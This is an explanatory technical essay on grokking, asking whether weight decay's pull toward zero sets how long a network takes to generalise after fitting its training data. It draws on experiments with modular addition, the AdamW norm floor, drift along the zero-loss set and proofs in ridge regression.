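# Weight decay as a pull toward zero, and whether it explains when grokking happens

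## Grokking and the claim that weight decay sets its timing

Grokking is when a neural network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. For a while, the network gets nearly every training example right but does little better than chance on other examples. With more training on the same data, it starts to get those right too. Weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, is a leading candidate for what determines the length of this delay. If that account is right, the delay is the time a slow and fairly simple process takes, and someone who knows the training settings could predict roughly how long it will last.

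A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. At each training step, a program computes the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move. The rule for turning gradients into moves is called the optimiser. Most of the experiments below use AdamW, a common optimiser that scales each weight's step by that weight's gradient history. Training accuracy is the share of right answers on the training examples, and test accuracy is the share on examples kept out of training.

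With weight decay, each training step also removes a fraction ηλ of every weight, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. The decay time, 1/(ηλ), is the number of steps in which decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a common choice in this literature, each step removes a thousandth of each weight and the decay time is 1,000 steps.

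### Modular addition and the grokking curve

The standard task is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 makes 13, because the count starts again at 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums. The experimenter picks some at random for training and keeps the rest for the test. The network receives each number as a bare symbol, so it can't tell from the input that 60 is next to 61. It can fit the training sums by memorizing each one, which doesn't help with the others, or by finding a rule that works for all the sums. The rule that trained networks find uses sines and cosines. The test separates the two clearly, because a pure lookup table should get about one test sum in 97 right, while the rule gets all of them.

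Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the sums modulo 97, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. In one run, training accuracy passed 99% at step 800 and test accuracy did so at step 1,800. The memorisation time, T_mem, is the first step at which training accuracy passes a stated threshold, and the grokking time, T_grok, is defined the same way for test accuracy. The grokking delay is T_grok minus T_mem, which was 1,000 steps in this run. Nine more runs from other random starting points had delays between 800 and 1,400 steps. All the times they list are multiples of 200, presumably because they checked accuracy every 200 steps, so small differences between runs mean little.

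The delay in that run equals the decay time exactly, but this is a coincidence, or at least too little to support a general rule. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) also trained a one-layer transformer with the same η and λ, on sums modulo 113, using 30% of the sums instead of half. The network had memorised the training set by about step 1,000, and its test loss fell only between about steps 9,000 and 13,000. The delay was about ten times as long, even though the decay time was the same. So the decay time can at best be a unit for measuring the delay. The number of units a given network needs depends on other things, probably including the share of the table in the training set.

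The measured delay also depends on the accuracy threshold. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, reports a run on sums modulo 17 in which a simpler network fitted its training data at about step 400, passed 50% test accuracy at about step 7,000 and passed 90% at about step 10,500. The delay is about 6,600 steps with the 50% threshold and 10,100 with the 90% threshold. A jump that looks vertical on the usual logarithmic time axis can take thousands of steps. Some researchers use 99% for T_grok and others use 95% or 90%, so delays from different papers are not directly comparable, though the way the delay changes within one paper's experiments usually is.

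### How the effect came to light

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered the effect at OpenAI while training small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables like the one above. Their opening example is division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but there was very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000, and test accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. The delay was also very sensitive to the amount of training data. For a table of permutations of five objects, with about 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%.

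Power and colleagues compared weight decay with several other changes to training on the permutation table, including added noise, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and different learning rates. Adding weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. This doesn't directly show that weight decay makes grokking happen sooner. But every run had the same limit of 100,000 steps, so a network that failed with little data may have needed more time.

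Two details in the same paper fit less well with the idea that the pull toward zero is what matters. First, Power and colleagues also tried a version of weight decay that pulls each weight toward its random starting value instead of toward zero. This helped too, though not quite as much, and they concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of the benefit. Second, the curve that introduced grokking, with its million-step wait, comes from a division run trained without weight decay. According to the appendix, they switched it off to show how late generalisation can begin.

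The claim that weight decay sets the timing of grokking took its present form in *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). The paper treats a network's weights as one long vector and studies its length, the weight norm. In its account, networks that generalise sit near a particular norm, w_c, while networks that only fit the training data are plentiful at every larger norm. A network that starts with too large a norm, w₀, quickly finds a nearby fit, which leaves almost no gradient. Only weight decay still acts, and it shrinks the norm exponentially, so reaching w_c takes the decay time multiplied by ln(w₀/w_c). Halving the norm takes about 0.7 decay times, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 2.3. Because of the logarithm, even a large difference in starting norm changes the wait only moderately, whereas cutting λ to a tenth makes it ten times as long.

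Liu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which one small network learns to imitate another, starting from weights twice the usual size. When they varied λ between 0.03 and 1, the number of steps to 95% training accuracy did not change, but the number to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to λ.

### Three claims of different strength

The claim that weight decay sets the timing of grokking can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for a weaker version as evidence for a stronger one.

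- The scaling claim: with everything else fixed, the delay is proportional to the decay time, 1/(ηλ).
- The prediction claim: an exponential curve fitted to the total weight norm tells you how long the delay will be.
- The causal claim: shrinkage toward the origin is by itself what makes the network generalise.

The scaling claim is the easiest to test. If the same network is trained at many values of λ, plotting the delay against the decay time on logarithmic axes should give a straight line of slope 1. Kim did roughly this on the modulo-17 task with 27 combinations of settings and found a slope of 1.01. (Kim's optimiser has momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and multiplies the expected time by a known factor. Kim varied this factor too.) The agreement is close, but it comes from one architecture and one random seed, and the fit excludes runs that did not reach 90% test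 accuracy in time. In a rougher check, Nanda and Lieberum cut λ from 1 to 0.01, and their network still grokked but took 60 times as long, rather than the 100 times expected under strict proportionality.

A slope far from 1 would count against the scaling claim, as would a delay that changes when η goes up and λ goes down with their product held constant. Varying η alone is a weaker test than varying λ, because a lower learning rate also shrinks the gradient steps, so a longer delay would fit almost any account of grokking. Runs that never grok are hardly informative if they end long before the decay time. Khanh and colleagues saw no grokking in any of ten runs at λ = 0.01, but those runs ended within 15,000 steps, and the decay time at that setting is 100,000 steps.

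Even a slope of exactly 1 would not show that the total norm matters, because any slow process driven by weight decay has the same timescale, whichever weights it acts on. In Kim's derivation, the change that matters is a shift in the combinations of weights that affect the test outputs but not the training outputs. Other combinations shrink at the same rate without changing anything the network does.

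The prediction claim uses the norm to forecast the delay. In Khanh and colleagues' version, you wait until T_mem, record the squared norm V, and fit an exponential to its path over the next 50 to 100 steps. The fit gives a rate of decline and the level at which the curve will flatten out. The predicted delay is the logarithm of the ratio of the starting level to the final level, divided by the rate. The claim would be supported if forecasts made at T_mem were correct on runs not used to develop the method, preferably with other settings and other tasks. The forecasts should also be more accurate than assuming that the next run will take about as long as the previous ten.

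A close fit to the norm curve is not enough to show that weight decay sets the timing of grokking. It shows that the norm falls exponentially, which is roughly what weight decay does to any weights the gradient doesn't affect, but the network could start to generalise at any point along the curve. The fit also doesn't predict T_grok independently if it uses data all the way up to T_grok or takes the final norm from a finished run, because those inputs already contain information about the outcome.

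Passive measurement cannot settle the causal claim. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Khanh, Viet and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the norm falls and the network then generalises, either the norm controls grokking or both changes result from the same training dynamics. Telling these apart requires an intervention, such as holding the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step, or pushing it down directly, and measuring the effect on T_grok. The causal claim would be well supported if a network with its norm pinned high never generalised and one with its norm forced down generalised at once. Delayed generalisation at a constant or rising norm would count heavily against it, as would two networks with equal norms of which only one generalises.

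Another reason to distinguish shrinkage from weight decay as a whole is that, over thousands of steps, decay changes which weights survive as well as their overall size. Decay removes the same fraction from every weight, but the gradient rebuilds those that the training loss depends on. The change in which weights survive could cause generalisation, with the falling norm only a side effect. This would be compatible with the scaling claim, and quite possibly with the prediction claim, but it would contradict the causal claim.

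Much of the recent work on these questions comes from one overlapping group of authors, who have not settled on a single answer. In the delay-law paper, they argue that a drop in norm is necessary, because their theorem rules out any delay when the norm at T_mem is no higher than the norm after grokking. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), they use a control with matched norms to argue that the signal immediately before generalisation is instead a fall in the entropy of the network's internal representations. In the paper on the grokking timescale, they conclude that the norm governs how long grokking takes, but that grokking requires no particular norm. Because these papers share authors and mostly study the same small task, agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

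## How weight decay pulls every weight toward zero

A training step with weight decay moves the weight vector θ along the optimiser's step and also shrinks it slightly:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηu

Here u is the optimiser's step before the learning rate scales it. In plain gradient descent, u is the gradient. In AdamW, u is a running average of recent gradients, with each entry divided by that entry's typical recent size. To see what decay does by itself, set u to zero. Each step then multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps

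θₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ θ₀ ≈ e^(−ηλt) θ₀

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the norm halves in about 693 steps, which is the decay time of 1,000 steps multiplied by ln 2. The squared norm, V, halves in about 347 steps, because squaring doubles the exponent. With λ = 0.1, both take ten times as long. This factor of two is easy to overlook. In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) define an optimiser's rate of shrinkage by a bound on the squared norm, then apply the same rate to the norm itself, for which their definition guarantees only about half that rate.

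The meaning of λ also varies between papers. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, traces weight decay to a 1988 rule by Hanson and Pratt that multiplies the weights by 1 − λ at each step, without the learning rate η. The grokking papers multiply λ by η, so their λ = 1 corresponds to 0.001 in the older rule. Their λ = 1 is still high by current standards, since *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as typical for training language models.

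Putting the optimiser's steps back in changes the solution only by adding a sum:

θₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ θ₀ − η[uₜ₋₁ + (1 − ηλ)uₜ₋₂ + (1 − ηλ)²uₜ₋₃ + …]

Weight decay shrinks the contribution of each past step at the same rate as it shrinks the starting weights. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) therefore describes AdamW's weights as a moving average of its past updates over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. When a network has just memorised its training data, the steps that built the memorised solution lose 63% of their contribution in one decay time and 95% in three, unless later steps renew it.

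### Why shrinking alone changes no predictions

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction. Suppose a network has two weights, 3 and 4, so its weight vector has length 5. Halving both gives 1.5 and 2, which halves the length to 2.5 but leaves the direction unchanged. If each weight instead lost the same amount, say 1, the weights would become 2 and 3, and the direction would change.

For some networks, shrinking the vector without turning it cannot change a single prediction. Take a ReLU network, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and every layer except the last then sets negative results to zero. Suppose it has no biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its result. Now multiply every weight by a positive number c. The first layer's results become c times as large, because setting negatives to zero works the same way at any scale. The second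 layer multiplies these larger inputs by weights that are also c times as large, so its results grow by c². With L layers,

f(x; cθ) = cᴸ f(x; θ)

The network has one output for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the largest output. Multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. So if such a network has memorised its training sums and gets 1% of the test sums right, it will stay at 1% under weight decay alone until the numbers become too small for the computer to represent.

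Decay does change the loss, because it shrinks the outputs. In a three-layer network, one decay time reduces them to about 5% of their former size. If the outputs for two answers were 10 apart, the gap falls to 0.5, and the probability of the leading answer falls from above 99.99% to about 62%. As the outputs approach zero, all 97 answers become equally likely, and the loss on every example approaches ln 97, or about 4.6. A network that is confidently wrong on the test sums has a higher test loss than that. Because decay alone can lower this loss a long way without changing test accuracy, a drop in test loss is weak evidence that a network has started to generalise.

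When decay lowers the network's confidence on the training examples, the loss rises and the gradient returns. The gradient can turn the weight vector, and in a bias-free ReLU network any generalisation has to come from that turning. Together, decay and the gradient can move the weights through many different settings that all fit the training data. Shrinking the vector also makes it easier to turn. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that a step of a given size turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one.

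In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), from the same group as Khanh and colleagues, measured the angle between the current weight vector and the weight vector at T_mem. They used 36 runs that grokked, covering 12 combinations of task, architecture and training settings. By the time test accuracy reached 50%, the vector had turned by 53 degrees on average, whereas pure decay would not have turned it at all. The averages for individual combinations ranged from 44 to 73 degrees.

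The scaling argument is exact only for networks like the one above. It does not hold exactly for networks with biases, because a bias in the last layer is multiplied by c once, while the signal from the input is multiplied by c several times. As the weights shrink, the biases therefore account for more of the output. It also does not hold exactly for networks with attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input symbol contributes, because attention spreads more evenly when the weights that compute attention scores shrink. Truong and colleagues assume that their transformers approximately obey the scaling rule, and their theorem about the angle depends on that assumption.

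Many training programs also exempt some weights from decay. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) apply decay only to the weight vectors that multiply a neuron's inputs, leaving out biases and other parameters, and call this common and good practice. Wen and colleagues, who replace decay with a fixed norm for each weight matrix, similarly exempt the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols) and the gains of normalisation layers, because the size of these parameters can carry information.

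If some parameters are exempt from weight decay, even decay alone changes the direction of the full weight vector, because some entries shrink while others stay fixed. This can change the network's predictions, but there is no reason to expect them to improve. If the weights shrink to zero and the biases remain, the network gives the same output for every input. Exempt parameters that nothing else changes also contribute a constant to the total norm, so a total that includes them does not fall as a pure exponential.

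### How the optimiser changes the rate

Decay can enter training in two ways. Coupled decay, usually called L2 regularisation, adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. The optimiser then processes the penalty's gradient, λθ, together with the gradient of the original loss. Decoupled decay leaves the loss unchanged and shrinks the weights directly. The two methods give the same step in plain gradient descent but differ under other optimisers, and Loshchilov and Hutter note that common software libraries treated them as the same there too.

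Momentum is the simplest case in which they differ. A momentum optimiser keeps a running total, v, which retains a fraction β of its previous value at each step. Writing g for the gradient of the training loss, the two versions are

- coupled: v ← βv − η(g + λθ), then θ ← θ + v
- decoupled: v ← βv − ηg, then θ ← θ + v − ηλθ (using the old θ in the decay term)

In the coupled version, each small push toward zero is added to the running total and acts again on later steps, at strength β, then β², and so on. With β = 0.9, the total effect is ten times the original push. Kim derives the decay times for directions in which the training loss is flat, so that only decay acts: (1 − β)/(ηλ) for coupled decay and 1/(ηλ) for decoupled decay. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and β = 0.9, these are 100 and 1,000 steps. Kim confirmed the difference numerically in a synthetic linear model where every rate has an exact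 formula.

The formula for coupled decay holds only when decay is weak. Kim's condition is ηλ < (1 − √β)², or about 0.0026 at β = 0.9, which means λ below about 2.6 if η = 0.001. The formula becomes somewhat inaccurate as λ approaches that limit. At λ = 1, it gives a decay time of 100 steps, but the exact time is about 89. Above the limit, the weights overshoot zero and swing back and forth as they shrink. The swings die down at a rate that depends only on β, with a decay time of about 19 steps at β = 0.9, so raising λ further doesn't make the weights shrink faster.

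The factor of ten also depends on how the program defines momentum. Some optimisers, including Adam, keep a running average of gradients instead of a running total. They multiply each new gradient by 1 − β before adding it, which cancels the repetitions and gives coupled decay a decay time of about 1/(ηλ) as well. Kim warns that the comparison applies to the update rules exactly as written and that software libraries use other variants. To compare a delay reported with coupled decay to 1/(ηλ), you need to know which momentum convention the paper used.

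In Adam, coupling changes the direction of the decay as well as its speed. Adam divides each entry of its averaged gradient by that entry's typical recent size, and with coupled decay it divides the decay term too. Loshchilov and Hutter show that weights with large gradients then shrink by a smaller fraction than the others, and that no choice of penalty strength makes the result match decoupled decay. In the extreme case where the loss gradient is exactly zero, once older gradients have faded from its averages, Adam divides λθ by its typical size, λ|θ|. The λ cancels, so every weight moves toward zero by roughly η per step, regardless of its size. This happens in the second two-weight example above, where the vector turns.

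Coupled Adam is also more sensitive to λ than AdamW. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) derives, for a simplified network, a level of coupled decay above which training stalls near the starting weights. This level is far lower than the one for AdamW. AdamW is designed to avoid these complications by decaying the weights directly, so the half-lives at the start of this section apply to it when the gradient step is zero.

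In AdamW, the gradient step is rarely zero. Truong and colleagues ran AdamW and plain gradient descent with the same settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, on sums modulo 97. AdamW grokked in all three runs. Plain gradient descent reached only 1.9% training accuracy after 20,000 steps, when guessing would give about 1%. A plausible explanation is that decay removed a thousandth of each weight per step in both cases, but only AdamW took gradient steps large enough to offset it. They tried only one configuration, so the result is weak evidence about gradient descent in general.

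### The norm floor

AdamW's steps stay large even when the gradients are small, because dividing a gradient by its own typical size removes its scale. As a result, decay cannot pull the norm all the way to zero. Taking the squared length of both sides of the update gives

V_new = (1 − ηλ)²V − 2η(1 − ηλ)(θ·u) + η²‖u‖²

The first term is the shrinkage. Suppose for now that the steps are independent of each other and of the current weights, with entries of typical size 1. The middle term then averages to zero, and ‖u‖² is about C, the number of decayed weights. Each step removes about 2ηλV and adds η²C. These amounts balance at

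V∞ ≈ ηC/(2λ)

This is the norm floor, expressed as a squared norm. Kosson and colleagues derived it for the weights of a single neuron. They assume that the randomness from computing each gradient on a small batch of examples is much larger than the real signal, so the weights take a random walk. They report that the predictions hold well in a variety of real networks. Since the formula is proportional to C, summing it over all the neurons gives the same expression for the whole network.

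The floor changes the shape of the decline. It is now the excess over the floor that shrinks exponentially:

Vₜ = V∞ + (V₀ − V∞)e^(−2ηλt)

The floor V∞ makes little difference when the squared norm V is far above it. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, V takes about 352 steps to halve from 100 times V∞, compared with 347 under pure decay. Halving takes 693 steps from three times V∞. From twice V∞, V approaches half its starting value but never reaches it. Truong and colleagues fitted the curve with a floor and the pure exponential to 29 runs of a two-layer transformer. The first accounted for 99.4% of the variation in V. The second, which they fitted to log V, accounted for 98.0% of the variation in log V.

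Momentum complicates the derivation because each AdamW step largely repeats the one before. At β = 0.9, a single step is shorter than assumed above, with ‖u‖² closer to C/19. But each step also points partly in the same direction as recent steps, which are already part of θ, so the middle term no longer averages to zero. In a random walk, these two effects cancel and V∞ stays the same, but about 18/19 of the growth comes from the middle term and 1/19 from the squared step.

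This split matters for two later papers that seem at first to undermine the random-walk account. In *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, Chou (2025) trained an image classifier while cancelling the growth in norm caused by the part of each update perpendicular to the weights. The norm hardly changed, and accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 77.45% without the cancellation. Chou takes this as evidence against the geometric argument in *Rotational Equilibrium*, and derives the same floor by assuming that updates become independent of the weights. But with the usual β = 0.9, cancelling the perpendicular part removes only about a nineteenth of the growth. Even in a random walk, that would lower the norm by less than 3%, so the experiment can't really separate the two accounts.

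Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, measured the three terms directly in a small language model. Near the end of training, the overlap term made up 49.9% of the total, decay 48.6% and the squared step 1.5%. Ding interprets the overlap as a learning signal that pushes the weights outward. But a random walk with the same momentum and no learning would give similar shares at its floor, about 47%, 50% and 3%. A learning signal may well be present, but these shares are poor evidence for it. The run was also too short to reach the floor described here, because it lasted 20,000 steps and its decay time was never below 100,000.

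A better test is to put the numbers from a grokking network into the formula. The one-layer transformer that Truong and colleagues trained has about 220,000 weights, so with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 the predicted floor is V∞ ≈ 110. They measured a V of about 11,800 at T_mem, and it later levelled off at about 4% of that, or roughly 470. So V does stop falling well above zero, but at about four times the predicted value. The random-walk assumption is doubtful here anyway, because they computed every gradient from the whole training set, which leaves no batch noise. V probably settles higher because fitting the training data requires some fairly large weights, and the gradient rebuilds them as fast as decay shrinks them.

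The formula does worse when decay is weak. At λ = 0.01 it predicts a floor of 11,000, nearly as high as the V measured at T_mem with λ = 1. If that were right, the norm would hardly fall, however long the training. But Nanda and Lieberum's one-layer transformer grokked at λ = 0.01 with the same learning rate. Unless their network was very different in size or starting norm, either the true floor at small λ is much lower than the formula implies, or a network can grok without its norm falling much.

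The floor also affects how to test the scaling claim. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) restates the result as a norm proportional to √(η/λ). The level of the floor depends on the ratio of η to λ, while the speed of the approach depends on their product. Doubling η and halving λ therefore leaves the decay time unchanged but makes V∞ four times as high. If the grokking delay then changed slightly, that would not refute the scaling claim, especially if the network groks when its norm is already close to the floor, but a large change would be hard to reconcile with it.

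Networks can reach the same final weight norm and still generalise differently. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a random batch of examples. The norm fell quickly and then stayed within a narrow band. After they lowered the learning rate partway through training, runs with the same λ ended with the same norm and training loss, whatever learning rate they had started with. Their test errors differed, and the runs that had started with a large learning rate did best. None of these runs showed a grokking delay, so they are only indirect evidence about the causal claim.

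## What the pull does once the training data are fitted

A model with two weights, simple enough to solve by hand, shows how the weights' drift through settings that all fit the training data can produce grokking.

### Learning addition from 1 + 1 = 2

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trains the model

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

to add two numbers, using a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model gets this example right whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. The zero-loss set, meaning all the weight settings that fit the training data exactly, is therefore a straight line. Only one point on that line, (1, 1), adds every pair of numbers correctly.

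Suppose training starts at (3, −1). The model already fits its one example, since 3 − 1 = 2, but its answer for 2 + 5 is 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. Now train it by plain gradient descent on half the squared error, with weight decay. Both inputs in the training example are 1, so the gradient is the same for both weights. It can change their sum but not their difference, d = w₁ − w₂. Only decay acts on the difference, which starts at 4:

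dₜ = 4(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ 4e^(−ηλt)

Decay also pulls the sum below 2, but there the gradient pushes back. The sum settles at 4/(2 + λ), which is 1.99 when λ = 0.01. Treating it as exactly 2 gives w₁ = 1 + d/2 and w₂ = 1 − d/2. The error on a pair (a, b) and the squared norm are then

ŷ − (a + b) = (d/2)(a − b)

V = 2 + d²/2 = 2 + 8e^(−2ηλt)

The error for 2 + 5 starts at −6. After about 2.5 decay times its magnitude is below one half, so the answer rounds to 7. The training error stays close to zero throughout.

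V falls from 10 to 2 and stops there, because (1, 1) is the minimum-norm solution, the point of the zero-loss set nearest the origin. Shrinking the weights any further would raise the training loss above zero. A real network can have both this floor, which comes from the training data, and the norm floor of the previous section, which comes from the size of the optimiser's steps.

The norm and the test error also fall at different rates, because V depends on d² and the error depends on d. By the time the answer for 2 + 5 rounds to 7, V has fallen to about 2.06 and completed more than 99% of its fall.

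Musat's own run started at (−1, 1), where the model's answer to 1 + 1 is 0. The training loss became very low within about 10 steps, with the weights near (0, 2), but the test loss took a few hundred steps to do the same. With a smaller λ, the weights stayed closer to the line but took longer to reach (1, 1). In the original run, V started at 2, rose to about 4 and returned to about 2. The untrained and finished models had almost the same norm, so even here the solution that generalises can't be identified by its norm alone.

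On a line, there is only one direction that reduces the norm, so Musat repeated the experiment with three weights and the example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, for which the zero-loss set is a plane. From each of four starting points, the weights first reached the plane and then moved straight toward (1, 1, 1), along the path that reduces the norm most steeply without losing the fit.

### A fast arrival and a slow drift

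Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that a broad class of models behaves this way when weight decay is weak. They study gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as the learning rate goes to zero:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

Here F is the training loss without decay. One unit of time is 1/η steps, so a time of 1/λ is one decay time. As λ goes to zero, the path separates into two stages.

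- Fast arrival: over any fixed length of time, the path becomes indistinguishable from the path without weight decay. It leads to the same point of the zero-loss set.
- Slow drift: over times of order 1/λ, the weights move along the zero-loss set. The gradient cancels the part of the decay that points out of the set, and the remaining part moves the weights.

In symbols, the slow stage is

dw/dt = −λP(w)w

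where P(w) keeps only the part of a vector that runs along the set at w. Musat reached nearly the same result independently, and one of Musat's theorems explains why the gradient doesn't interfere with the drift. Close to the zero-loss set, the gradient is almost perpendicular to it, and the closer the weights are, the more nearly perpendicular it becomes.

Along the drift, V falls at the rate 2λ‖P(w)w‖². Since P(w)w is never longer than w, V cannot fall faster than it would under pure decay, and it falls more slowly wherever much of the pull points out of the set. The theorem therefore supports measuring the delay in units of the decay time, but it does not determine how many units the delay lasts.

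That number can be large. In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 table built from three underlying patterns. Their model stored the table as a product of two smaller matrices, with room for ten patterns. With λ = 0.001, it fitted the visible entries by about time 1 and recovered the whole table by about time 10,000, or ten decay times. A small ReLU network trained on ten points with the same λ took until about time 100,000, or a hundred decay times, to reach a solution that generalised much better.

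The drift ends where the remaining pull is zero. On a flat zero-loss set, as in linear regression, this happens only at the minimum-norm solution. A curved set can have several such points, and the weights may stop at one whose norm is smallest only among nearby solutions.

The theorem also needs assumptions that exclude most of the grokking experiments described so far. The loss must be smooth, which rules out ReLU networks, although the example above shows similar behaviour. It must rise steeply enough in every direction that leaves the set. The most restrictive assumption is that the weights stay bounded when training without decay. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a network that gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger. No finite weights give zero loss, so there is no zero-loss set to drift along. Boursier and colleagues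 leave this case open.

Gradient flow also leaves out momentum, random batches and Adam. Adam affects the direction of the drift because, under its rescaling, the push that keeps the network fitted is generally no longer perpendicular to the zero-loss set. Weight decay still causes the drift, but the drift need not follow the direction that reduces the norm fastest, and the norm need not fall at every moment.

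Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem does not cover test data. Boursier and colleagues point out that it does not by itself imply that test loss improves during the slow stage. They link the slow stage to test loss by observing that smaller weights often go with better generalisation. A smooth drift also does not explain why test accuracy often rises abruptly.

Musat's simulation of sums modulo 37 fills part of this gap. At every step, the program solved for the smallest second layer that made all the training outputs exactly right, then moved the first layer in the direction that most reduced the combined norm of both layers. The training loss was zero throughout, so any change in test accuracy came from reducing the norm. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000, or two decay times. This is good evidence that reducing the norm along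 the zero-loss set can be enough for generalisation on this kind of task. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, which doesn't solve for the best second layer at every step. Musat also trained small networks normally on modular addition with squared loss, and their updates matched the predicted direction most closely during grokking.

### Directions that matter only for unseen examples

The weights can drift in many directions at once, and not all of them affect the test error. Kim divides the directions into three kinds: those that change the outputs on training examples, those that change only the outputs on unseen examples, and those that change no outputs. In the addition model, changing the sum of the weights alters the answer to 1 + 1, while changing their difference alters only the answers to unseen pairs. Adding a weight w₃ for an input that is always zero would create a direction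 that changes no outputs.

If w₃ starts at 30, V starts at 910 instead of 10. It still falls to 2, and the test error follows the same course. But the delay formula of Khanh and colleagues depends on the total norm, so its logarithm is ln 5, or 1.6, without w₃ and ln 455, or 6.1, with it. The formula therefore predicts a delay almost four times as long, even though the real delay is unchanged.

Models with equal norms can also perform differently on unseen sums. The weights (3, −1, 0) and (1, 1, √8) both have V = 10 and both fit the training example, but the first model gets nearly every unseen sum wrong, while the second gets them all right.

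Kim proves the general version for models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, trained with squared loss, momentum and coupled decay. After the quickly fading parts have gone, the gap between the test loss at step k and its final value is

gap ≈ Aρᵏ + Bρ²ᵏ

where ρ, a number slightly below 1, is the fraction of the drifting weights that survives each step. Both A and B depend only on the component of the weights that affects unseen examples alone. The training loss has no such slow term. The total norm also includes the directions that change nothing, so its curve can have the right rate and still give the wrong delay, which depends on how large the relevant component was to begin with.

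Kim checked this on a synthetic model with 60 weights, 20-dimensional inputs and eight training examples. Eight directions in weight space affect the training outputs, 12 affect only the outputs on unseen inputs, and 40 affect no outputs. At step 3,000, long after the model had fitted its data, Kim multiplied the weights' component along the 12 directions by a factor c between 0.03 and 30, and rescaled its momentum to match. The training outputs changed by no more than rounding error. The time for the component to fall below a fixed threshold shifted by 480 × ln c steps, as the theory predicts. Doubling the component delayed the crossing by about 330 steps, and multiplying it by 30 delayed it by about 1,630.

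Kim timed the component itself, not test accuracy, in a model that satisfies the theorem's assumptions exactly. The match confirms, as Kim says, that the algebra and the code agree, but it is not evidence about deep networks. It is useful because it specifies an intervention that changes only this component, leaves the training outputs the same, and tests whether grokking comes earlier or later by the predicted amount. Kim has not yet done this in a network that learns its own features.

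In such a network, the three kinds of direction are harder to separate. Kim calculated them for the modulo-17 network, whose grokking time scaled almost exactly with the decay time, after it had fitted its data but before it generalised. Of its 6,528 directions, 3,842 left the training outputs unchanged, at least for small movements, and at least 2,040 of these affected the outputs on a sample of unseen sums. But the weights' component along the directions calculated at that point shrank several times more slowly than the test loss. Kim attributes this to the directions turning as the network learned new features. The split is exact for the linear model, but holds only temporarily in a network that groks.

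### A proven delay in ridge regression

A full proof of grokking has to show that the model fits its training data early, still does badly on other data long afterwards, and eventually does well on it. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves this for several cases with large starting weights and small weight decay, in which the early phase of training leads to overfitting and the late phase corrects it. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) object that the earlier paper's method for neural networks only guarantees that training reaches a point where the norm stops falling, which is not enough to prove generalisation.

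Xu and colleagues prove all three parts for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared norm. They train by plain gradient descent, and they assume that some setting θ* of the weights gives the right answer for every input. There are n training examples and m weights, with m larger than n, and the starting weights are random with variance ν². Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test loss is no more than c. With high probability, given enough examples, enough weights and a small enough λ,

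t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ημ)

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/σ) + ‖θ*‖)²)] / (4ηλ)

Here θ₀ is the starting weight vector and b is an upper limit on the length of an input's feature vector. The symbol μ stands for the smallest non-zero curvature of the training loss, which sets how fast the gradient fits the hardest part of the data. The symbol σ stands for the smallest mean squared size of the features in any direction. (The main text prints n instead of η in the second denominator, but the proof has η.)

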